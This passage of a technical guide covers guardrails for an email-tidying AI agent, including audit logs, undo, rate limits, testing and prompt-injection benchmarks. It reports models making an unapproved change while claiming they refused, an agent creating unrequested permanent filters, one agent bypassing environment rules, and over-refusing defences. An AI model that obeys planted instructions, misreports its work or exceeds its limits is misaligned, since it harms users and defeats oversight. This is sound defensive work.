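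The two descriptions have different consequences for the newsletter task. Under Mynavi's version, an agent that Google allows to send mail might need no confirmation if the colleague works at the same company. Neither report defines how many changes count as a bulk edit, so a developer can't be sure that archiving 200 messages will trigger a prompt. Google also plans approvals that expire after a set time, which would suit an agent that tidies the mailbox every night.

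In September 2026, Anthropic's Gmail connector for Claude had a separate setting for each tool. According to Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you*, the choices were "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Block". Tools that only read mail defaulted to "Always allow", and tools that write or delete defaulted to "Needs approval". With these defaults, the user would have had to approve the summary before Claude sent it.

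On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on three of its paid plans from the following week. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* explains that in this mode Claude can send email without asking, unless an automated check flags the action or the user's organisation requires approval. It warns, "The check can miss risky actions." To approve each email, users have to choose Manual mode or, where available, set the tool to "Always ask".

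The evidence for this change comes from Anthropic's published comparison of its judge with human reviewers. That comparison covers Claude Code, where the testers saw dozens of prompts, but not email. A user who sends one summary per task sees only one prompt, and an email to the wrong person can't be reversed. Until someone has tested the judge on email, it is safer to keep the confirmation prompt for sending email.

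### What to record, and where

An audit log is a record of who did what, when and with what result. The broker handles every request from the sandbox, so it is the natural place to write the log.

| Field | Example from the newsletter task |
|---|---|
| Time and entry number | 14:02:07, entry 412 |
| User, task and agent | The account, an ID for the user's request, the agent's client ID |
| Program | A fingerprint of the script, with the script stored separately |
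| Operation and targets | Archive, with 200 message IDs |
| State before the change | Which of the messages had the Inbox label |
| Decision | Allowed or refused, and which version of the rules applied |
| Approval | Who approved it, when, and the exact prompt they saw |
| Result | Gmail's reply, or "unknown" if the connection dropped |

The broker should create the log entry before it calls Gmail and add the result afterwards, so that a crash leaves an unfinished entry rather than none. It should also record refused requests, because a refused email to a stranger may be the only sign that someone has planted an instruction in the mailbox. The log shouldn't contain the text of messages, because that would give attackers a second copy of the mailbox to steal.

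The log has to be outside the sandbox, where the code can't write to it. Hostile code would erase its own entries, and even an honest program asked to clear out old files might delete the log. The entries should also record what the broker observed, not the agent's account of its work. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, by Wang and colleagues, treats how a record is produced and how it is protected from changes as separate properties. An engineer needs both, because a protected log can still be inaccurate if it contains only the agent's claims.

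Their survey also distinguishes information that influences a decision from information that justifies it. Suppose the log shows that a program read a newsletter containing an outside address and then issued a request to email the invoices to that address. The newsletter probably influenced the request but doesn't justify it, since the user never mentioned the address.

### Comparing the broker's log with Google's

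Google keeps its own log of what outside agents do in Workspace and of the approvals users give, according to Mynavi News. Administrators can already review agents' activity, and Google plans to give users a history too.

| What happened | Broker's log | Google's log |
|---|---|---|
| The script archived 300 bank notices by mistake | The message IDs, the script and the approval | Changes under the agent's client ID |
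| The script tried to email the invoices to a stranger | A refused request | Nothing, because the request never reached Google |
| A thief used the token on another computer | Nothing | Activity under the agent's client ID |

Comparing the broker's log with Google's is a good way to find out whether something has bypassed the broker. If the broker's log contains nine archiving requests and Google's contains ten, another program is probably using the token. Neither log can show what the colleague did with the summary after reading it.

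### Signed records

Someone with access to the log's storage could still change the entries, but a digital signature makes such changes detectable. The signer computes a fingerprint of the record and combines it with a private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to that exact record, but only someone who can use the private key can create a valid signature.

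*Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, August 2026) demonstrates an agent that handles refunds for a shop. The agent signs each refund, and the database verifies the signature before storing the record. A separate audit program later rechecks the stored records. If an intruder changes a $149 refund to $10,000 directly in the database, the signature no longer matches and the audit program raises an alert.

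For real use, Saboo and Dong recommend giving each agent its own key, stored in a hardware module that never releases it. The version developers can run on their own computers instead uses HMAC, which creates and verifies signatures with the same secret key. HMAC detects changes by an intruder who doesn't have the key. But anyone who can verify a record can also forge one, so the signature can't prove which keyholder wrote the record.

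Google's post claims signing provides non-repudiation, meaning the signer can't later deny having written the record. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* describes a link to "the signing identity associated with the agent". This is more accurate, because a program that takes over the agent's identity can have the hardware sign a record without obtaining the key.

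A valid signature also doesn't establish that the action was right. In the demonstration, an attacker with a $149 order tells the agent to refund $10,000. If the agent obeyed and nothing else stopped the refund, it would have a genuine signature and pass every later audit. Saboo and Dong therefore put a separate gateway with fixed limits in front of the database. A signed entry in the mail broker's log can likewise prove that the broker archived the boarding pass, but not that the boarding pass was correctly classified as a newsletter.

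Signing records one at a time doesn't reveal whether someone has deleted one, because the rest remain valid. The usual remedy is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone removes entry 411, the fingerprint stored in entry 412 no longer matches the entry before it. The broker can also send the latest fingerprint to another computer at regular intervals, which exposes deletions at the end of the log. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on agents and found few that reported tamper-evident records.

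### Undo in place of approval

If people are poor at judging requests in advance, they may do better once they can see the result. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a runtime that carries out an agent's action first and then lets the user decide whether to keep the result. For web services, a language model writes the call that would reverse the action, such as one that deletes a message the agent has just posted. For files, the runtime uses version control, which stores earlier versions. If an action can't be undone, GoEX relies on damage confinement, which limits the possible harm by restricting what the agent can reach.

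GoEX was mainly a design, and an undo written by a model can be wrong. The approach also depends on the user looking at the result, which may not happen when an agent runs overnight.

Later systems, such as Caper, adopted the idea mostly for files. Claude Code doesn't send edits inside a project to its judge, because the user can inspect them through version control. For mail and file sharing, Google and Anthropic have relied more on checks before the action. A mail broker can still offer an undo for archiving that is more dependable than GoEX's, because an engineer can write and test it once. The undo only has to put the Inbox label back on the messages in the log.

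### Minutes until someone notices

The amount of damage to undo depends on the program's speed and on how long it runs before someone stops it:

```
messages affected = messages per minute × minutes until someone stops it
```

A faulty script that sends Gmail one request per second, each archiving 1,000 messages, would empty the 12,000-message inbox in 12 seconds. If a broker allowed only one batch of 200 messages a minute, this would take about an hour, giving the user more time to intervene.

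| Someone stops it after | No rate limit | 200 a minute | 200 a minute, 2,000 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 12,000 | 200 | 200 |
| 5 minutes | 12,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30 minutes | 12,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| 8 hours | 12,000 | 12,000 | 2,000 |

The rate limit helps only if someone is watching. When the script runs overnight, only the cap on the total protects the user, because the rate limit alone would still let the script empty the inbox within an hour. The broker should therefore notify the user when archiving begins, with a button to stop it.

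An engineer can also use the formula to choose the limit. If the user normally sees a notification within 15 minutes and could manage to sort out 300 messages, the limit should be 20 messages a minute. Archiving the 1,800 newsletters would then take an hour and a half, which hardly matters for a task that runs in the background.

A provider's daily quota is no substitute, because even if each request archived only one message, the script could archive 5,000 messages within minutes, before the user noticed, using up the free MCP quota that Gerke reports.

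### How long a change stays reversible

Archiving has no deadline, but deleted items and old versions of files do. These are the usual periods, some of which an administrator can change:

| What the program did | How to reverse it | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Moved Gmail messages or Drive files to the trash | Restore them from the trash | 30 days |
| Emptied the trash of a company's Workspace account | Ask an administrator to restore the items | 25 days |
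| Permanently deleted mail in a Microsoft 365 work account | Recover it from a hidden folder | 14 days, or up to 30 if an administrator extends it |
| Deleted a OneDrive file | Restore it from the recycle bin | 30 days for personal accounts, 93 for work accounts |
| Replaced a PDF or other uploaded file in Drive | Restore an earlier version | 30 days or 100 versions |

A file can reach the limit on versions much sooner than the limit on days. If a buggy loop saves a file 150 times, the original may disappear the same day unless the user has marked that version to keep. Google Docs and Sheets have a longer version history, although Google sometimes merges older versions.

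The broker should carry out an undo from its log instead of leaving it to the agent, because the agent's memory of what it changed may be incomplete, especially after compaction. The log also records which messages were in the inbox before the agent acted, so the broker won't return messages to the inbox that the user had archived months ago. It should skip any message the user has moved since the agent's change.

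Sharing settings have no equivalent of the trash folder for deleted files. If a program opens a folder to anyone with the link, the user can turn that access off, but restoring the earlier list of people with access requires a record of who was on it.

A sent email usually cannot be taken back. Gmail's "Undo Send" works by delaying the message for up to 30 seconds, and Outlook's recall works only within the same organisation. A broker can add a longer delay, for instance by holding every approved email for ten minutes so the user can cancel it. Sending the summary at a fixed time, as a precaution against hidden signals in its timing, would also give the user time to cancel.

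Nobody can take back disclosed information either, and the company that runs the agent may also keep copies. When Claude retrieves mail, Anthropic stores it with the chat, so a user who wants it gone has to delete the chat as well as disconnect the account.

### Revoking access

Revoking the agent's access prevents further harm but doesn't reverse what has already happened. A user can disconnect Claude from Gmail in Claude's settings or delete the connection in their Google account. According to Help Net Security, Google says that revoking an OAuth grant ends access immediately, but Google's developer documentation warns that a revocation may take some time to have full effect. With Microsoft, an access token can remain valid until it expires, typically after about an hour, unless the app and the service both support a faster check. An agent archiving 200 messages a minute could archive the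 whole mailbox in an hour.

Switching off the broker stops the generated program faster than revoking the token, because the program can't reach the account without the broker. If someone may have stolen the token, the user also has to revoke it, because a thief could use it without the broker.

After a mistake, the user should stop the program, let the broker undo the changes and only then revoke the token, because the broker needs a working token to return the messages to the inbox. After a suspected theft, the user should revoke the token at once and grant a new one so the broker can undo the changes. In either case, revoking the token doesn't close links to files that the program has already shared, so the user has to find those links in the log and withdraw them one by one.

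## Testing whether the guardrails hold

If nothing has gone wrong, the user can't tell whether the broker is working or has never faced a harmful request. An engineer can test the broker by making forbidden requests on a disposable account with invented data.

### Preparing the account

For the newsletter task, the account needs about 3,000 invented messages to exceed the limit of 2,000. Gmail's programming interface lets a program insert backdated messages, so even a new account can contain old newsletters. The engineer adds some bank notices, a boarding pass and a password-reset message with a made-up code that appears nowhere else. If the code later turns up in another email or a log, the contents of that message have leaked. A second disposable account serves as the stranger's address, so the engineer can check that nothing arrives there.

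A fixed script should make the test requests instead of the agent. If an agent declines to email a stranger, the broker never receives the request and so isn't tested. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) used this method to examine how nine agent toolkits pause for human approval. It replaced the model with a stub, a simple stand-in, so that the results didn't depend on a model's choices.

### The tests in order

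1. Make one permitted request of each kind and check that it works. Otherwise, a broken broker that refuses everything would pass the remaining tests.
2. Make each forbidden request, such as moving a message to the trash, emailing the second account or connecting to Gmail directly from the sandbox. Check that each one fails and that the broker logs every request it refuses.
3. Compare the account's messages, labels, filters and sent mail with a copy made before the forbidden requests. Use a separate read-only credential for this, so that a fault in the broker can't hide a change.
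4. Test each limit just below and just above its value, starting a new task for each pair.
5. Stop the broker and check that every call fails. Restart it partway through a task, after 1,900 messages, and check that it allows only 100 more.
6. Repeat all the tests after every change to the model, the harness or the service's interface.

For the newsletter broker, the limits give these pairs:

| Limit | Should succeed | Should fail |
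|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 200 messages | 201 messages |
| Total per task | The 2,000th message | The 2,001st message |
| Age | Six months and one minute | One minute less than six months |
| Length of the draft | 2,000 characters | 2,001 characters |
| Drafts per task | The fifth draft | The sixth draft |
| Emails per task | The first email | A second email with a different draft |

Comparing the account before and after a run matters because an agent's report of its own work can be false. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) ran nine models on simulated company databases and compared the data before and after each of 2,128 runs. One task required the agent to wait for a board's approval before making a change. Models from one family made the change but said they had refused, so someone who read only the transcripts would have recorded a safe refusal.

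One run without damage is also weak evidence about anything that depends on a model. In Khurdi's main results, no combination of model and task caused damage every time. Claude Opus 4.6 made the unapproved change in 5 of 32 runs, so a single run would have missed it 84% of the time. At that rate, an engineer would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The broker's fixed rules should produce the same result each time for the same request, so varied requests test them better than repeated ones.

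The engineer should also stop any service the broker relies on, such as a model judge or the disk that holds the log. Yang's AgentTrust includes 13 automated tests of this kind. If its judge is unreachable or the reviewer crashes, the action must go to a person for review instead of running automatically.

The tests are worth repeating after a change of model because models differ greatly in how often they follow planted instructions. In *Kairos* (2026), such instructions succeeded in 35.0% of email, calendar and file tests with GPT-4.1, but in only 5.8% with Qwen3.6-35B, when neither had a defence. An engineer who had tested only with Qwen would badly underestimate how often the guardrails would be needed after a switch to GPT-4.1. For agents that use Google's services, the move to its MCP servers by February 2027 is another reason to retest, because it changes the interface.

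### What agent benchmarks measure

Benchmarks test the agent and its defences together, usually with the model making its own choices. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the format that many later tests use. Each security test pairs a user's request with an attacker's goal, such as sending a security code to an outside address. The simulated accounts contain planted instructions for the agent to pursue that goal. The original version combined 97 user tasks, 40 of them involving email, calendars and files, with attackers' goals to make 629 security tests.

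After each run, ordinary code checks the contents of the simulated accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model for this because planted text that misled the agent might also mislead the examiner. They report three figures:

- the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it
- the share it completes correctly during an attack
- the share of attacks that achieve their goal

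All three are necessary, because an agent can resist every attack by doing nothing. *CapLite* (2026) tested defences on small models using a newer version of AgentDojo with 949 pairs of tasks and attacks. With a defence called DRIFT, four of the models that resisted every attack completed fewer than 10% of the tasks, as did one model using CaMeL. *Render Before Reading* (2026) found a milder form of this problem with Claude Haiku 4.5. No attack succeeded under the default instructions, but the agent often put off financial actions because the request lacked details, so the researchers told it to act without asking for clarification.

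*ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the newsletter task. It tested six models on 44 tasks in copies of Gmail, Google Calendar, Docs, Drive and Slack that behave like the real services. In 24 of the tasks, the agent had an opportunity to do harm, for example by deleting protected mail. Using OpenClaw with instructions for the services and some safety rules, the models completed 39% to 63% of the ordinary tasks and took unsafe actions in 7% to 23% of runs on the other 24. Without the instructions, the unsafe share was at most 4%, but only because the models could hardly use the services. When asked for a one-time cleanup, Claude Opus 4.6 created more than 23 permanent Gmail filters. The newsletter broker would have blocked this because none of its operations creates a filter.

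The harness also affected safety. Li and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite took unsafe actions in 33% of runs with Google's Gemini CLI, compared with 23% in OpenClaw. They attribute the difference to Gemini CLI's fail-open design; OpenClaw refuses shell commands that aren't on a short allowlist. Two other harnesses made little difference, so this isn't evidence that model makers' own harnesses are generally less safe.

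### Results from 2026

The table gives AgentDojo results from three papers. The row for DeepSeek Flash comes from *GRAD* (2026). The next three come from *CT0* (2026), which describes a cybersecurity model that can also guard an agent. The rest come from *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), which recalculated results for AgentDojo's built-in defences with a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

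| Agent's model | Defence | User tasks | Completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | None | 35 | 97.1% | 1.4% |
| CT0 | None | 32 | 72% | 25% |
| CT0 | CT0's "System-1" guard | 32 | 41% | 6% |
| CT0 | CT0's "System-2" guard | 32 | 69% | 3% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | None | 76 | 67.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | Detector for planted instructions | 76 | 42.1% | 7.9% |
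| GPT-4o (2024) | Model chooses the tools in advance | 76 | 69.7% | 6.5% |

Two defences that stop similar shares of attacks can differ greatly in how many useful tasks the agent still completes. With GPT-4o, the detector stopped about the same share of attacks as choosing the tools in advance, which is a simple allowlist. But with the detector, the agent failed more than a third of the tasks it had completed without a defence, while the allowlist caused no measurable loss.

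Guardrails can also reduce the number of tasks that newer models complete. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter called PIGuard reduced the success rate of a fixed set of attacks on DeepSeek-v4-Pro to 0.0%, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks that AutoDojo generated still succeeded 8.2% of the time. Defences that stop a fixed set of attacks often do worse against attackers who adapt to them. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the failure rate of one earlier defence rose from single digits to over 95% against such attackers.

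With no defence in place, only one of 70 attacks succeeded against DeepSeek Flash. A benchmark like this can barely measure what a guardrail adds to such a model, because a drop from one success to none could easily be chance. The scripted tests avoid this problem by sending the broker a forbidden request every time.

The scoring method also affects the results. Across its models, *INFUSE* (2026) counted 19.6% of attacks as successful with a model judge but 15.4% with a fixed check. An engineer comparing two products should therefore run both on the same tasks with the same scoring.

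### Faults in the guardrail's own code

A guardrail is software, so ordinary programming errors can make it fail even if the model behaves well. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (June 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues examined the source code of one system, OpenClaw. They collected the 602 security advisories published for it between 31 January and 15 May, and kept the 446 for which they could recover both the fix and the earlier, faulty code in a form their tools could read. A published advisory and a matching fix therefore confirm each fault.

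These were among the most common kinds:

| Fault | Advisories | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization bypass | 77 | A request gets past a permission check |
| Path traversal | 31 | A file name leads outside the permitted folder |
| Command injection | 30 | Text meant as data runs as a command |
| Server-side request forgery | 20 | An outsider gets the software to contact an address it shouldn't |
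| Missing authorization | 18 | The software performs an action without a permission check |
| Incomplete denylist | 16 | A list of forbidden things leaves one out |

About a third of the 446 faults were rated "high" or "critical" in severity. Zhang and colleagues point out that every part of such an agent runs with all of the agent's privileges, so a mistake in a minor part can expose the user's files and passwords. A broker in a separate process limits this danger because a fault in the harness doesn't reveal the mail token, although a fault in the broker still could.

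Automatic scanners miss many faults, even with rules written for agents. Two standard scanners flagged 22% and 14% of 217 faults. With the researchers' rules for agents, they flagged 67% and 75%. All the faults were published after the researchers had finished writing those rules. The measure is lenient, because the researchers counted any warning in a file that the repair later changed as a detection.

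The special rules produced more than 3,000 warnings with each scanner on OpenClaw's current code. One reviewer checked 50 of these, and only six matched the fault the rule described. Incomplete denylists were especially hard to detect, because a list with a missing entry looks like a complete one. Neither scanner flagged more than half of them, which is another reason to prefer an allowlist.

The OpenClaw audit shows that engineers should test the checking code with malformed input, such as missing fields or a number where the broker requires text. It doesn't show whether OpenClaw has more faults than other agents, because it examined no others and a popular open-source project attracts many people looking for faults.

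### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose an engineer runs the newsletter agent 300 times, each time with a different invented mailbox and planted text, and it never emails the stranger. If the agent fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

```
(1 − p)^300 = 0.05
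p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%
```

A failure rate of about 1% is therefore still compatible with the result. At that rate, an agent that ran every night would fail three or four times a year. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate, so lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs.

The calculation works only if the trials are independent. In *CT0*, a guard that used fixed text patterns stopped all 64 attacks, which gives an upper limit of 4.6%. But the attacks were two on each of 32 tasks, and *GRAD* warns that several attacks on one task don't count as independent tasks. If both attacks on a task always succeed or fail together, there are only 32 independent trials and the limit rises to 8.9%.

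Even a million clean runs would not bound the success rate of attacks of a kind that wasn't tested. In benchmarks, the attacker's goal usually has little to do with the user's request. For example, the attacker may try to change a password while the agent is arranging a payment. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead tested goals that resemble the correct result, such as a payment to the right account on the wrong date. With three attempts per test, all seven models tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, were more vulnerable to these goals than to unrelated ones. The gap was large even for Meta-SecAlign-70B, which was trained specifically to resist prompt injection. On language tasks such as summarising a document, unrelated goals succeeded against it at least once in 3.2% of tests, compared with 36.7% for goals that introduced an error and 18.4% for harmful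 ones.

In the newsletter task, an attack of this kind might put a wrong figure in the summary sent to the colleague. The broker would allow the email because the recipient and length are correct, and a test that only checked for emails to strangers would pass.

### Combining two checks

An engineer may try to reduce failures by adding a second check. The share of harmful scripts that gets past both is:

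```
both miss = first misses × second misses, given that the first missed
```

Suppose each check misses 10% of harmful scripts. Out of 1,000 harmful scripts, the first misses 100, and the result depends on how the second does on those 100:

| Second check's misses among those 100 | Scripts that get past both | Combined miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10, because the errors are independent | 10 | 1% |
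| 50, because the errors partly overlap | 50 | 5% |
| 100, because both fail on the same scripts | 100 | 10% |

Two judges built on the same model are likely to fail together. A model judge and a fixed limit on recipients are less likely to, but they can still share a weakness, such as a process whose crash disables both.

The engineer can measure the overlap by giving both checks the same harmful scripts and counting the ones that both miss. To claim that both miss fewer than about 1% of harmful scripts, the engineer needs some 300 independent scripts with no shared misses. As with a single reviewer, the measured rate wouldn't apply to an attacker who can test scripts against both checks. The second check also adds false alarms, which matter most when harmful scripts are rare.

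### A template for an assurance statement

A claim that the agent "is secure" is too vague to test. An assurance statement should specify what the engineer assumed about the code, what the guardrail prevents, which components have to work and what evidence supports the claim. Yang is clear about which components have to work, explaining that AgentTrust runs inside the agent's own trust boundary and that an attacker who already controls the agent's software is out of scope. AgentTrust's test results therefore can't support a claim about such an attacker.

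An assessment of guardrails should separate test results from reports of incidents. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) describes a report of an agent that found a way around its environment's rules and saved the method for later use. The paper proposes safeguards but says this incident doesn't prove they would have stopped the agent.

The statement also needs an end date or a condition that ends it. *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (2026) evaluates a control against the model in use, the period the evidence covers and the current policy. A change to any of these is a reason to test the control again.

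| Part | What to write | Example for the newsletter broker |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption about the code | Whether it may be mistaken, steered or hostile, and what it can reach | Hostile code that can send the broker any request but can't escape the sandbox |
| Property claimed | A statement that a test could prove false | In one task, the program can archive at most 2,000 messages, all more than six months old, and send at most one email, only to bob@example.com |
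| Not claimed | Harms that the property leaves open | That the archived messages are newsletters, or that the summary is true and contains nothing private |
| Components trusted | Everything whose failure could make the claim false | The sandbox, the broker and its computer, Gmail's record of dates and recipients, and the secrecy of the token |
| Evidence | Each test, its date, the number of trials and the result, with incidents listed separately | All limit and shutdown tests passed; no violations in 300 independent, varied sequences of requests, so the failure rate for sequences of this kind is below about 1% at 95% confidence |
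| Valid until | The versions tested and the changes that require new tests | The next change to the broker, its rules, the sandbox, the model, the harness or Gmail's interface |
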